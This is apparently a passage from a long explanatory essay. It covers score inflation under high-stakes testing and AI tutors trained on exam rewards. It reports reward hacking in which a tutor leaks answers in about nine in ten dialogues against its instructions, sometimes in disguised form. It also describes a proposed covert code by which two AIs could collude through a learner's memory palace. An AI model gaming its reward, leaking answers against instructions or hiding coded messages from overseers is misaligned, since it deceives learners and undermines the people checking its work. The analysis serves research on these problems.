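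Chicago's students also took an Illinois state exam that didn't count under the new policy. Their scores on it were rising before 1997 and kept rising, but without a comparable jump. After allowing for the earlier trend, Jacob estimated that the policy slightly lowered state exam scores. But Chicago's schools had treated the state exam as the important one until the mid-1990s, so they may have shifted some of their attention from it to the other exam.

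For the question-by-question analysis, he compared students who took the same version of the Iowa test in 1994, 1996 and 1998. In mathematics, the share of right answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on basic questions, such as calculation and ordering numbers, and by 1.7 points on more complex ones, such as estimation and word problems. Calculation with fractions improved most, by nearly 5.7 points. Students made no apparent progress in choosing effective strategies for word problems, and little or none in solving problems with several steps or reading charts and tables.

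These are the results one would expect if teachers had concentrated on skills that the Iowa test emphasises more than the state exam does. That shift is mostly reallocation, not coaching, so the gain in fractions may be real even though the total score overstates how much the children improved at using mathematics to solve problems.

In reading, by contrast, students improved about equally on every type of question, but much more on those at the end of the exam. The share of right answers rose by 3.6 percentage points on the first fifth of the questions and by almost 6.7 on the last fifth. Jacob suggests that students had begun to concentrate for the whole exam instead of giving up partway through. He calculates that extra guessing could explain only 10 to 15 percent of the gains, and he and Steven Levitt had estimated elsewhere that increased cheating by teachers explained an extremely small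 part.

When scores rise because children try harder on the day of the test, it is hard to classify the rise as inflation. If the children used to give up early, their old scores understated what they could do, and the new ones may be more accurate. But the rise, which is what the teacher is rewarded for, still overstates how much their reading improved.

Chicago's schools also placed more students in special education, where many students' scores didn't count. The share of students in special education rose from 11.6 to 13.9 percent in the grades Jacob studied. The schools also shifted their teaching toward mathematics and reading. Scores in science and social studies, which had no consequences attached, went up too, but mathematics and reading scores rose two to four times as much.

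### Paying teachers in Kenya and India

American policies usually came with other reforms, so their effects are hard to isolate. Researchers in Kenya and India avoided that problem by choosing at random which schools could earn rewards.

Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer ran a trial in 100 Kenyan primary schools (*Teacher Incentives*, 2010). In half of them, teachers could win prizes worth 21 to 43 percent of a month's salary if their school was among the best or most improved on the district's exams. Students who missed the exam counted against the school, so teachers couldn't gain by keeping weak students at home.

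Scores rose on the exams that determined the prizes but not on other exams, and the gain did not last after the programme ended. Teachers seem to have responded to little besides the prize formula. They held more exam preparation sessions but didn't turn up more often or set more homework. More enrolled students sat the exam, as the penalty for absence had encouraged, but no fewer dropped out of school.

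Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, found much more encouraging results in 300 rural government schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. They divided the schools equally into three groups: one paid teachers bonuses for their own students' results, one paid bonuses for the whole school's results, and a control group paid no bonuses. The average bonus was only about 3 percent of annual pay. After two years, students in the schools with bonuses scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the control group in mathematics and 0.17 higher in language.

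The test included two kinds of questions to show whether teachers were drilling. Mechanical questions were like those in the textbook, while conceptual questions covered the same material in an unfamiliar form. A mechanical question might ask a child to multiply 8 by 6. A conceptual one might ask which number goes in the gap in "8 + 8 + 8 = 8 × ...", which a child who has only memorised the tables may not be able to answer. Scores rose on both kinds. The students also did better in science and social studies, for which the teachers received no bonus.

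Indian teachers were absent as often as before, much like the Kenyan ones. When they were at school, they taught more actively, and they reported giving extra classes, homework and practice tests. So they also prepared students for the test, but their students seem to have learned the subject from this preparation.

The exams themselves are one likely reason for the difference. In Kenya, the prizes depended on existing district exams, so teachers knew what kind of questions to expect. In India, the researchers commissioned a test that children could not do well on just by knowing the textbook exercises, so a teacher who wanted a bonus had good reason to teach them to recognise multiplication when it looked unfamiliar.

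The rewards also differed. A Kenyan school had to beat other schools, so a teacher might reasonably have thought that extra work wouldn't change the outcome. An Indian bonus grew with the students' average improvement above a small minimum, so nearly any progress raised the bonus. Teaching activity in the Indian schools was also low to begin with. Teachers with time to spare can work harder on the rewarded subjects without neglecting the others, which avoids the trade-off in Holmström and Milgrom's model.

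Glewwe and colleagues checked for inflation with separate exams that had no bearing on the prizes, while the main Indian results come from the test that determined the bonuses. The results on conceptual questions and in unrewarded subjects make it unlikely that the Indian gains were mostly inflation, but they don't show how much of the gain would have carried over to another mathematics test.

### Real gains and their limits

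Evidence from the United States also suggests that pressure on schools can raise skill. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 made every state test its students and penalise schools that fell short. Some states already had such systems. Dee and Jacob (2011), in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*, compared those states with the ones for which the law was new. If the law worked, NAEP scores should have improved more in the second group.

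Fourth-grade mathematics scores on NAEP rose by about 0.23 standard deviations by 2007. Dee and Jacob also found signs of improvement in eighth-grade mathematics, especially among groups that had traditionally scored low, but none in reading. Schools weren't rewarded for their NAEP scores, so coaching for a state exam is a poor explanation of the mathematics gains. Jacob had also found score inflation in Chicago and in several states, which is consistent with these results because a rise in scores can be partly inflation and partly real.

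Grissmer, Flanagan and colleagues (2000), in *Improving Student Achievement*, had reached a similar view from earlier NAEP results. In most states, they found significant mathematics gains that extra resources couldn't explain, and they thought reform efforts were the likely cause. Those efforts included more than exam rewards, so this evidence is less direct. Winters, Greene and Trivitt (2008), in *Building on the Basics*, cite earlier research that found no systematic manipulation of Florida's high-stakes test results.

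Another way to check a score is to see how students fare later. In *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, Deming, Cohodes and colleagues (2016) followed Texan high school students of the 1990s into adulthood. When a school was in danger of being rated "Low-Performing", its students did better on the state exam. They were also more likely to attend college and complete a four-year degree, and they earned more at age 25, outcomes that exam tricks are unlikely to have caused.

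Pressure to earn a higher rating, rather than to avoid the lowest one, had no overall benefit. Low-scoring students in schools under this pressure completed much less education and earned much less as adults. The researchers suggest that schools may have moved some of these students into special education, where their scores did not count. Pressure over ratings therefore helped some students and seriously harmed others in the same state, on the same exam and in the same decade, depending on what their school had to do to improve its rating.

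Research on coaching for the SAT, the American college admissions test, suggests that practice alone can raise scores only by a limited amount. Most estimates put the gain on the mathematics section at about 10 to 20 points on a scale from 200 to 800, which is less than a fifth of a standard deviation. That is much smaller than many of the discrepancies between state exams and NAEP.

In their 2016 study, Koretz and colleagues give two reasons for caution about this comparison. The first is that SAT preparation works differently from preparation in schools, where the teacher decides what a class does for a whole year. A short course may add little to a score even if years of narrow teaching add a lot. The second is that the SAT research is weaker. Families choose whether to pay for coaching, so researchers must adjust statistically for differences between coached and uncoached students, whereas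 most studies of schools can compare the same students, or randomly equivalent groups, on two tests.

### Students near the pass mark and in poor schools

Many reward systems are based on how many students pass, so a student's progress counts only if it moves them from failing to passing. If the pass mark is 60, raising a student from 58 to 61 adds one pass. Raising one student from 20 to 45 and another from 75 to 95 adds none, although they gain 45 points between them.

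Researchers have described schools that shift attention towards "bubble students", whose expected scores are just below the pass mark, and away from students who are comfortably above or far below it. This is usually called educational triage. Bubble students then make more progress than others on high-stakes exams, but the researchers who looked for the same advantage on low-stakes tests did not find it, so the extra attention seems to have helped students pass more than it helped them learn.

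In Chicago, Jacob found that students who had previously scored between the 10th and 50th percentiles gained more than classmates above or below that range. *Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) found that middle-scoring students there improved after the city introduced its policy and again after No Child Left Behind, while the weakest students did not. But in Jacob's study, differences between students were smaller than differences between schools. A sixth-grader in one of the lowest-scoring schools gained 0.16 standard deviations more in mathematics than a comparable student in one of the highest-scoring schools.

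The lowest-scoring schools were the ones at real risk of probation, so larger gains there show that the pressure worked as intended, but don't show that those gains were more inflated than elsewhere. On the Illinois state exam, scores in the lowest-scoring schools didn't change significantly after the policy began, while scores in the best schools fell by 0.13 to 0.14 standard deviations. Stronger schools may have cut more of the material tested on the state exam, perhaps because they had been teaching more of it.

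Other research does point to greater inflation among disadvantaged students. In several studies that Koretz and colleagues review, poor, black and Hispanic students caught up with others on state exams but not on audit tests, as happened in Texas. In surveys and classroom studies, teachers in schools with many such students are also more likely to drill exam-style questions and teach test-taking strategies. These schools tend to have the lowest scores and so face the most pressure.

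The 1991 study by Koretz and colleagues is an exception. They had expected more inflation among low-scoring minority students, but the change in a school's results on the old test was almost unrelated to its ethnic make-up or poverty. The sample may have had too little variation for a pattern to show, because black, Hispanic and other non-Asian minority students made up at least 70 percent of enrolment in three-quarters of the schools.

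If disadvantaged students have the most inflated scores, rewarding scores can hide the problem it was supposed to solve. A parent or official in Texas who trusted the state exam would have believed that black and Hispanic children were rapidly catching up, and might have seen less need to help them.

### Predictable questions

Score inflation is common when exams have high stakes, and it is sometimes several times as large as the real gain. But teachers who are rewarded for scores can also teach more, as they did in India and apparently in fourth-grade mathematics under No Child Left Behind. One leading explanation for the difference is how predictable the exam is.

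Some of the best evidence for this comes from comparing questions within the same exam. Shen sorted questions by how "teachable" they were, and Koretz and colleagues report that schools improved more over time on the teachable ones and that this difference was larger in disadvantaged schools. In New York, Jennings, Bearak and Koretz found that black and Hispanic students had narrowed the gap in mathematics by improving on questions about standards that the state tested predictably.

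A less predictable exam cannot solve the whole problem. None of these studies changed only the exam's predictability. The programs in Kenya and India also differed in how teachers earned the money and how much harder they could work. Reading scores in Chicago rose because students tried harder near the end of the exam, which has little to do with guessing the questions. A less predictable exam might not have helped the low-scoring Texas students who lost out when their schools pursued a higher rating, because the schools could still have improved their ratings by leaving those students out.

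## What does an AI rewarded for exam results learn to teach?

A teacher who coaches for an exam has usually noticed a pattern in it, such as the same two triangles coming up every year. An AI rewarded for exam results can end up teaching such patterns without having noticed anything about the exam. Suppose an AI tutor happens to remark in a few dialogues that the answers to a certain kind of question are nearly always whole numbers, and the learners who hear this do slightly better. Training then makes the remark more common. After thousands of dialogues, it may appear in every lesson, although neither the developers nor the AI set out to teach a trick.

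The other behaviors that training strengthens depend on the exam. Time spent on a topic that never comes up earns no reward, so lessons are likely to narrow to the topics that are tested, as Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts for human workers. If the question pool is small, drilling learners to recall answers is likely to raise marks. If the exam consists of the problem that the tutor and learner have just discussed, the easiest way for the tutor to secure a high mark is to state the solution, a behavior researchers call answer leakage.

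### How an AI differs from a teacher

An AI gets far more practice than a teacher. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' tutor held roughly 16,000 dialogues in a training run that took two days and cost about $400. A teacher who gave ten individual tutorials every school day would need about nine years to give as many. With that much practice, an AI can learn to exploit patterns in an exam that are too faint for a person to notice, because training reinforces a way of teaching even if its reward is only slightly higher on average.

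Teachers also have professional norms, and many would refuse to read out the answers before a test, whatever the bonus. A language model picks up some similar habits from its earlier training and its developers' instructions, but it isn't rewarded for keeping them when its reward is based on exam results.

Human memory limits an AI tutor as much as it limits a teacher. Suppose a learner can retain 30 memorised answers from a one-hour lesson. If the exam draws from a pool of 60 equally likely questions, those answers add up to 50 percentage points to the expected mark. If the pool has 30,000, they add at most a tenth of a point, and teaching a method that works for even one question in twenty can raise the mark far more. A simulated learner usually has no such limit, because the entire lesson remains available to it during the exam.

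### A tutor rewarded for right answers

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to testing these predictions. Their tutor began as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model with seven billion parameters. The learner was another small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It could read a conversation and respond to it, but its parameters stayed fixed throughout.

Each dialogue dealt with one mathematics problem that had a single numerical answer. Either the student model opened with an attempt or the tutor spoke first, and they then alternated for up to 16 turns in total. Afterwards, the student model wrote eight separate solutions with the conversation still in view. The share of correct solutions, called the solve rate, served as the exam mark.

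A third language model acted as judge. It checked whether the tutor had given away the solution or done the main steps itself. It also checked whether the tutor's messages were short and natural and left most of the talking to the student. The judge ruled twice on each matter, and one rejection among the four rulings was enough to trigger a penalty, λ. Apart from some small bonuses and deductions for format and length, the tutor's reward was

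R = solve rate, if every ruling accepted the dialogue,

R = solve rate − λ, if any ruling rejected it.

With λ = 0, the tutor is rewarded only for the exam mark. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained versions of the tutor with different penalties and tested them on 500 new problems. A model from a different family then judged whether the tutor had leaked the solution in each dialogue.

| Tutor | Rise in solve rate, in points | Dialogues that leaked the solution |
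| --- | --- | --- |
| Before this training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Using the exam reward alone more than tripled the improvement in the solve rate. It also tripled the share of dialogues in which the tutor leaked the solution, to about nine in ten. The tutor was instructed never to reveal the answer, but it did so in some dialogues even before training.

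Some of the leaks were less obvious. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues describe tutors with a low penalty that turned part of the answer into a question, such as "2+3=?". The student model supplies the 5 and appears to take part, but the tutor has already done the thinking.

### Learning and copying

Because the exam repeated the problem just discussed, the tutor earned the same reward whether the student model had understood the method or copied the answer. The student model seems to have copied often when λ was 0. On its own, it solved about a quarter of the problems in the dataset, so a rise of 36 points brings it to around 60 percent, close to the 66 percent that the tutor model solved before it was trained to teach. A student that only repeated the tutor's answers would also score close to the tutor's own accuracy.

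Large models not trained as tutors showed a similar pattern. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a larger model from the same family as the tutor, raised the solve rate by 38.7 points but gave away the solution in 61 percent of dialogues. A ranking by solve rate alone would place it near the top.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present their results as a trade-off between the student's success and good teaching, since versions of the tutor that leaked less generally had lower solve rates. That trade-off may be smaller than it looks. Raising λ from 0 to 1.5 lowered the solve rate by 15 points, but if those points came from copied answers, a real student would have lost nothing and might even have learned more from the stricter tutor. The solve rates can't show whether this is so, because both tutors' students were tested on the same problem they had been tutored on, with the conversation in view.

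The same paper acknowledges that the proper measure of learning is a delayed test of transfer, in which students apply what they learned to other problems some time later. Macina, Kapur and Sachan's safeguards against copying solve part of the problem, but their tutor could still be rewarded for teaching a procedure that works on the rewritten problem and few others.

### Penalising bad teaching

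The judge's penalty clearly helped. With λ = 0.5, the tutor leaked slightly less often than before training and still raised the solve rate by 31 points. In terms of Holmström and Milgrom's model, the designers had begun to measure the neglected task as well.

In theory, a large enough penalty should remove leaks altogether. Suppose the student model's solve rate is p after a good dialogue and q after one that leaks the solution. The good dialogue earns p and the leak earns q − λ, so leaking pays only if

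q − p > λ.

Solve rates lie between 0 and 1, so leaking can't raise the solve rate by more than 1. With λ = 0.5, leaking still earns the AI more reward than honest teaching on a hard problem where the student's solve rate is 20 percent after honest teaching and 90 percent after a leak. With λ = 1 or more, leaking should never earn more.

More dialogues leaked when λ was 1 (18.4 percent) than when it was 0.75, even though the penalty was higher. One possible reason is that the judge misses some leaks. If it catches a leak with probability d, the expected penalty is dλ, so when λ is 1 and the judge catches half the leaks, the expected penalty is 0.5.

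The training method may be another reason. It compares eight dialogues about the same problem, and if the judge rejects all eight, they receive the same penalty, which doesn't affect how they compare. The dialogue with the highest solve rate still ranks highest, so training strengthens the most effective leak. The penalty makes a difference only when the judge accepts at least one of the eight. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also report only one result for each penalty, so some of the unevenness may be chance.

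They tried a stricter version in which a rejected dialogue earned −λ whatever the solve rate, so a leak received no credit for the right answers it produced. With λ = 1, leaks fell to 5.3 percent, but the solve rate rose by only 12.6 points. When they let the tutor write private notes before each reply, the solve rate rose by 20.5 points and 6.9 percent of dialogues leaked. When they removed the solve rate from the reward, leaks fell to 3.4 percent and the solve rate rose by 7.6 points, less than with the untrained model. Rewarding only the judge's approval trained the tutor to avoid rejection, and including the solve rate also trained it to help students reach the right answer.

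A judge that looks for good manners can also miss bad teaching. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present a dialogue with the tutor trained at λ = 0.75 as an example of good guidance. In the problem, a student means to square a number on a calculator but presses the square root key by mistake and gets 9. The task is to find what the right key would have given. The number must have been 81, so the answer is 81², or 6,561. But the tutor tells the student that the correct answer "would have been 81", adds that it is not giving the answer away, and asks the question again. The student replies 81, and the tutor congratulates them on working it out.

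That dialogue leaks a wrong answer, 81. The paper contrasts it with what it presents as a bad example, in which another model, DeepSeek-V3, works through the same problem for the student and reaches the correct answer, 6,561. In training, the solve rate would have counted against the first dialogue because 81 earns no marks, so the exam reward can penalize a mistake that the judge's criteria don't cover.

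The leakage figures may also miss some leaks, because the judge in the final test, though a different model from the one in training, used the same written instructions on what counts as a leak. If those instructions leave out a certain kind of leak, both judges may miss it, and a tutor trained against the first may have learned to leak that way. However, there is some independent evidence that the penalty improved the teaching. A model that scores the quality of tutors' replies, and that had no part in the reward, gave the untrained tutor −0.2, the λ = 0 tutor −2.8 and the λ = 1.5 tutor 4.4.

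### What simulated learners leave out

A tutor trained on a simulated learner becomes good at teaching that learner. If people respond differently, the tutor may teach them less well than its reward suggests. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used a single student model for all their training and did not test the tutor on real students.

*StudentSim* trained simulated learners on records of real people to make them more lifelike. For chess, it trained a small language model on 100,000 records from 100 players on the website Lichess, then adapted copies to 30 other players. The copies predicted the player's actual move about 51 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for GPT-5.4, a much larger model that was asked to imitate the same people.

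In the chess simulators' training data, each example of a response to advice contains a player's mistake, advice about it, and the better move that follows. A language model wrote the advice and a chess engine supplied the better move, so the correct move always follows the advice, regardless of how a real player would have responded. After training, the simulators switched to the recommended move in 91 percent of cases. Real players are probably harder to teach, and training a tutor on these simulators gives it little incentive to learn which explanations confuse people.

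The chess tutor's exam was also a second attempt by the simulated player at the position the tutor had just discussed. The tutor can therefore easily earn the reward by naming the best move, even if its explanation is false. For example, it might say that the player's bishop is under attack when it isn't, and recommend a queen move that happens to be excellent. The simulated player makes the move, and the tutor gets full credit.

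Competitive players rated advice from three versions of the tutor: one without reinforcement learning, one trained with GPT-5.4 as its simulated learner, and one trained with the *StudentSim* simulator. They found no misleading factual error in 75.7 percent of responses from the first version, 71.6 percent from the GPT-5.4 version and 90.5 percent from the *StudentSim* version. With 74 ratings, the gap between the first two is about three responses, so it is weak evidence that the reward made the advice less accurate. But rewarding the tutor for GPT-5.4's revised move evidently didn't make the advice more accurate either.

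The *StudentSim* version did much better, but its reward also included a penalty for misdescribing the board and another for departing from the intended teaching style. These penalties target almost exactly what the raters were judging, so they may account for most of the large gains in accuracy and in how well the advice suited the student. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that a more lifelike simulator makes a better tutor, but it does suggest that developers who want true explanations should reward them directly. The raters judged only the quality of the advice, and nobody measured whether it improved anyone's chess.

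A simulator can also contain a false belief about learning that a tutor then exploits. Chung and colleagues came across a case while preparing their Python course for schools in Taipei. Their algorithm chose the difficulty of each practice problem on a scale from 0 to 3, and they tried out several training methods on simulated students first. The reward for each choice was

r = 1 − 0.25 · |chosen difficulty − suitable difficulty|,

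where the suitable difficulty rose as the student's skill improved. One standard method of reinforcement learning responded to this reward by setting the hardest problem every time.

This is probably because the simulator assumed that every student learns faster from harder problems. Consider a module of 15 problems, ignoring some extra penalties for starting too hard or changing difficulty badly. A beginner should start at difficulty 0, so the hardest problem earns only 0.25 points at first. But under the study's equations, even the slowest learner in the model is ready for the hardest problems after four problems. A tutor that always sets the hardest problem therefore earns 12.75 of a possible 15 points with the slowest learner and 14.25 with the fastest. This strategy earns nearly as many points as judging each student correctly, and it is much simpler.

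A real beginner given only the hardest problems might give up. In a pilot study, Chung and colleagues found signs that harder problems helped students who already knew some Python but not those who didn't, though the analysis covered only 28 students. In the simulation, they addressed this problem by increasing the penalty for hard problems early on. They used a different algorithm in the schools.

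### Scheduling lessons by test score

Systems that have taught real people had less opportunity to use these tricks, because most chose among materials that people had written. A system that only decides which lesson comes next can't give away an answer, but it can still shift time towards whatever the exam tests.

Bassen, Balaji and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities*, built a scheduler for a short online course in linear algebra and tried it on Amazon employees. The course had a video, a written explanation, a worked example and a practice question for each of three skills, making twelve activities of about five minutes each. Learners took a six-question test at the start and the same test at the end, with no feedback on their answers in between.

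The scheduler's reward, once its separate parts are added together, was

R = 1 + (questions wrong at first and right at the end) − 0.2 · (activities assigned).

An activity was worth assigning only if it was likely to add an average of at least 0.2 right answers per learner, for example by helping one learner in five answer one more question correctly. An activity that taught something valuable but untested could only lower the reward. Cutting a course from ten activities to four was worth 1.2 points, the same as 1.2 more right answers out of six.

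The formula also ignores losses. A learner who gets one new question right and forgets how to do another earns the scheduler a full point, though their score hasn't changed. Bassen and colleagues sensibly chose this to keep lucky guesses on the first test and careless slips on the second from interfering with the algorithm's learning, but as a result the scheduler isn't rewarded for protecting what a learner already knows.

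During the experiment, the scheduler cut the number of activities it assigned each learner from about ten to about four, while the average gain on the test held steady. Learners under the scheduler gained more than a group that did all twelve activities in a fixed order. They gained about as much as a group that chose their own path, but more people in that group dropped out, so its results may come from the more motivated learners.

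With four activities for each skill, many were probably redundant, so the drop from ten activities to four may have saved people time. Or some of the skipped activities may have taught parts of linear algebra that the six questions didn't test. The scheduler's later choices somewhat support the first interpretation. The activities it used most were a video that defines vectors, a practice question on adding them, and a video and a worked example on measuring their size, which together covered all three skills. It rarely assigned the video on vector addition, but a learner could perhaps pick that up from the practice question.

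The short course may also have had an advantage unrelated to how much it taught. Twelve activities take about an hour and four about twenty minutes, so learners on the short course took the final test with the first test fresher in their minds. A test a month later, with new questions, would have distinguished lasting knowledge from short-term memory. Bassen and colleagues measured learning only with the six questions that set the reward. They also recorded the number of activities, the dropout rate and learners' opinions of the course.

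### Hints for children

Ruan and colleagues gave their system somewhat more freedom. It chose among four kinds of reply while children worked out whether a boat could carry a box of chocolates. Educators had written all the replies in advance. As in the Amazon course, the main part of the reward counted improvements on individual test questions but not losses.

Because the final test differed from the first only in its numbers, a child who learned to multiply length by width by height could do well without knowing what volume is. The reward therefore favoured teaching the procedure, and the small deduction for hints did little to change that. But the tutor could hardly drill anything, because its hints were tied to the chocolate problem and came in a fixed order, and it controlled only when to give them.

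After 28 rounds of training with about ten children each, the system's choices still varied a lot. This is a practical limit on exam rewards with human learners. A child's improvement also depends on age, mood and how much there was left to learn, so it takes many children to find out which reply helped. The system had barely learned to teach children or to coach them for the exam, so the absence of obvious tricks here is weak evidence of what the same reward would do after 16,000 lessons.

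Children with the guide improved by 0.84 questions on average, and those without it by 0.44, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers then trained a fixed version of the tutor to imitate the choices made during the first study, and tested it on 17 new children, with another 18 as a control group. The children with the guide again did better on average, but the difference was not significant.

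The encouraging result for children with the lowest starting scores is also uncertain. They improved by about two questions out of eight in both studies. In the second study, this was significantly more than in the control group, but only before the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Only seven low-scoring children in that study had used the guide. The guide also came with a story that the control group didn't get, and children given the guide and story spent about four times as long on the task. Ruan and colleagues doubt that time explains the pattern, because children with higher starting scores also spent longer and didn't benefit in the same way.

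Apart from the test, Ruan and colleagues measured how engaged the children were, whether they finished and how long they took. None of these other measures would show whether a child could find the volume of a shape other than a box.

### An exam that wasn't the reward

The best evidence that such a system can help people learn comes from the course in Taipei, where the exam was not the reward. Chung and colleagues rewarded their algorithm for matching the difficulty of each problem to the student's estimated skill, as in the formula above. The designers set the pace themselves, based on teaching research and the pilot study. They used the final exam only to see whether the students had learned.

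The algorithm estimated skill from how many serious attempts a student needed to solve a problem. A language model counted these attempts, leaving out resubmissions that only fixed a typo or the spacing. The researchers couldn't rely on right and wrong answers, because students had to solve each problem before moving on and could try as often as they liked, with a chatbot to help. Everyone who finished therefore had a perfect record in practice, regardless of what they could do alone.

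The 770 students in the analysis all used the same chatbot and were randomly assigned either problems chosen by the algorithm or a fixed sequence from easy to hard. Outside graders marked the exam, which students took unaided. Students given the algorithm's problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on average. This gain came mostly from beginners, who scored about 0.22 higher, while the difference was close to zero among students who already knew some Python.

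The algorithm was not rewarded for exam marks, so training could not have taught it to exploit predictable patterns in the exam. The practice problems may have resembled the exam, because the language model that drafted them had source material that included past exams. But both groups drew on the same bank of problems, so any resemblance should have helped them about equally. The students with adaptive practice completed about as many problems as the others, but spent more time on them and made more attempts. They also had more productive conversations with the chatbot, asking more often for explanations and less often for answers. Chung and colleagues think this extra engagement accounts for nearly all of the gain, though they caution that they didn't assign engagement at random.

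One written exam at the end of five months would also have been a poor training signal. A student who finished the course had solved around 150 problems, and the algorithm couldn't determine from a single mark which of those 150 choices had helped. Rewarding each choice for its difficulty gives feedback at every step and removes the incentive to coach, but the system is then only as good as the designers' idea of the right pace.

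## Can an exam be designed so that coaching does not pay?

Chung and colleagues avoided coaching by leaving the exam out of the reward. The alternative is to keep the exam in the reward but change it, so that an AI gets more reward for teaching the subject than for teaching exam tricks.

### Armstrong's full design

Armstrong's basic scheme, with one AI, one learner and one question, works only if the designers have a large pool of questions that the learner can understand. He was more interested in subjects where the exact questions are far too technical for people, such as what the world will look like if they adopt a certain plan. His full design therefore adds a second AI:

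1. Both AIs start with the same beliefs about the subject.
2. The designers assemble a vast pool of technical yes/no questions. Given the AIs' starting beliefs, "yes" and "no" are about equally likely for each question. The pool also contains the negation of every question.
3. The first AI receives new evidence, updates its beliefs and explains the subject to the learner.
4. Most of the time, nothing else happens. Occasionally, a random draw triggers a surprise exam, and another draw picks one question from the pool.
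5. The second AI, which hasn't seen the new evidence and never meets the learner, rewrites the question in words the learner is likely to understand.
6. The learner answers yes or no. Both AIs earn a reward if the answer is right.

Armstrong compares the second AI to an invigilator who explains what an exam question means. An invigilator who knew the answer and wanted the student to pass could tell them, so the second AI doesn't get the evidence. It could still question the learner at length, work out what the first AI said, and infer the answer. Keeping the two apart prevents this.

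The negations stop the first AI from exploiting a pool in which one answer is more common. If the right answer to 90 percent of the questions were "no", the AI could tell the learner to say "no" every time and get 90 percent of the marks. When every question has its negation in the pool, a learner who always gives the same answer is right exactly half the time.

Using negations would not by itself stop the second AI from giving hints. If the starting beliefs make a claim 95 percent likely, the second AI could phrase both the claim and its negation so that the likelier answer is obvious. The learner would then be right 95 percent of the time without having learned anything from the first AI. The second AI can't give a useful hint if the starting beliefs are evenly balanced.

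One way to produce balanced questions is to take any quantity the AIs can predict and ask whether it will exceed its median forecast, which their starting beliefs give it a 50% chance of exceeding. But such questions can miss a serious misunderstanding. Suppose the median forecast for the world's population in 2050 is 9.7 billion, and the first AI then learns that the plan will kill everyone. The right answer to "Will the population exceed 9.7 billion?" is "no", but a learner who only expects a slightly lower birth rate would also answer "no". Asking whether anyone will be alive would expose the misunderstanding, but the starting beliefs make "yes" almost certain, so the rule excludes that question.

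The surprise exams save time because in most conversations the learner just listens to the explanation and acts on it. The first AI can't predict which conversations will lead to an exam, so it has the same reason to explain well in all of them. Armstrong suggested elsewhere that an exam in one conversation out of a thousand might be enough.

That rate doesn't change which explanation earns the most on average, but it makes learning by trial and reward very slow. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' tutor held about 16,000 dialogues in training, which would have produced only 16 exams. A single yes/no answer is also a poor guide to how good a lesson was. If one lesson leaves learners able to answer 70 percent of the pool and another 60 percent, it takes about 180 exams per lesson to distinguish the difference clearly from chance. Rare exams therefore suit an AI that already understands how it earns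 its reward better than one still learning to teach.

### How large does the pool have to be?

Armstrong relies on the weakness of human memory to prevent rote learning. Suppose a learner can memorise 40 answers and guesses on every other question. In a pool of N yes/no questions, counting each question and its negation as one, the expected score is

40/N + ½ · (1 − 40/N) = ½ + 20/N.

The same learner could instead use the time to learn a method that gives the right answer to 75 percent of the questions. Memorising gives a higher score if the pool is small, and the two scores are equal when 20/N = ¼, or N = 80.

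| Question pool | Memorising 40 answers | Learning the method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 questions | 90% | 75% |
| 80 questions | 75% | 75% |
| 5,000 questions | 50.4% | 75% |

If the best available method is less reliable, the pool has to be larger. A method that is right 55 percent of the time beats memorising 40 answers only when the pool has more than 400 questions. Beyond a few thousand, extra questions add very little protection, because memorising already gives a score barely above guessing.

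These figures assume that each memorised answer helps with only one question. Suppose instead that a computer generated the 5,000 questions from 12 templates by changing the names and numbers, and that each template has a shortcut that always works, much as the ratio 3:4:5 works for many exam triangles. A learner who memorises the 12 shortcuts scores 100 percent, so the AI has no reason to teach the method.

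If all templates are equally common, the formula still holds with N as the number of templates, so the exam must have more than 80 of them for the method to beat 40 shortcuts. The protection is weaker when some templates are more common than others. If the 12 most common of an exam's 200 templates supply 60 percent of the questions, a learner who has shortcuts for those 12 and guesses on everything else scores 80 percent.

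Armstrong argues that if the pool of questions is too large for even a machine to memorise, passing will take some kind of compression, understanding or simplification. That seems right, but the compression could be a short list of tricks that work on many similar questions. Only varied questions prevent this, and variety is harder to produce by machine than a large number of questions.

### The memory palace

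A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that the two AIs could cooperate without the learner understanding anything. The first AI would compress its advice into a short string and have the learner memorise it using a memory palace, a technique of picturing items in the rooms of a familiar building. The second AI would then get the string from the learner and use it to answer the question.

Armstrong replied that the second AI gets no information from the learner, so it would have to tell them how to use a string it had never seen. He doubted this would work in most situations. The commenter answered that the second AI could turn a technical question into something like "is the third object in the memory palace a warm color". Armstrong conceded that this could work if the learner could do better that way than by understanding, and was willing to.

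He gave two reasons for hope. One was that with a billion or more questions, memorised data might not perform better than something close to real understanding, though he called this the big unknown. Whether memorised data performs better depends on how much the answers have in common. If they are unrelated, a code for 40 answers is no better than a list of them. But if they all follow from ten yes/no facts about the plan, the learner can store those facts as ten coloured objects, and the second AI can translate any question into an instruction such as "say yes if the third object is warm and the seventh is cool". The learner can then answer a billion questions correctly without knowing what any of them is about.

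So in subjects where a few facts explain a lot, a large pool gives little protection against the code. These are also the subjects people are most likely to understand.

His other, stronger reason was that the code is brittle. Both AIs have to know exactly what each object stands for, so designers might be able to break the code by making each AI less certain about the other. For example, they could train several versions of the second AI separately and choose one at random for the exam. A plain explanation of the plan would help the learner whichever version was chosen, but a private code would help only if that version knew it. Training the two AIs together would be risky. Both are rewarded when the learner is right, so training would strengthen a code as readily as a good explanation.

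People could also read the rewritten questions. They would probably notice one about coloured objects in an imaginary building, but they could miss a subtler code. The problem hardly arises in ordinary tutoring, because there is no second AI to decode anything and the learner must be able to apply what the tutor taught.

### Finding suitable questions

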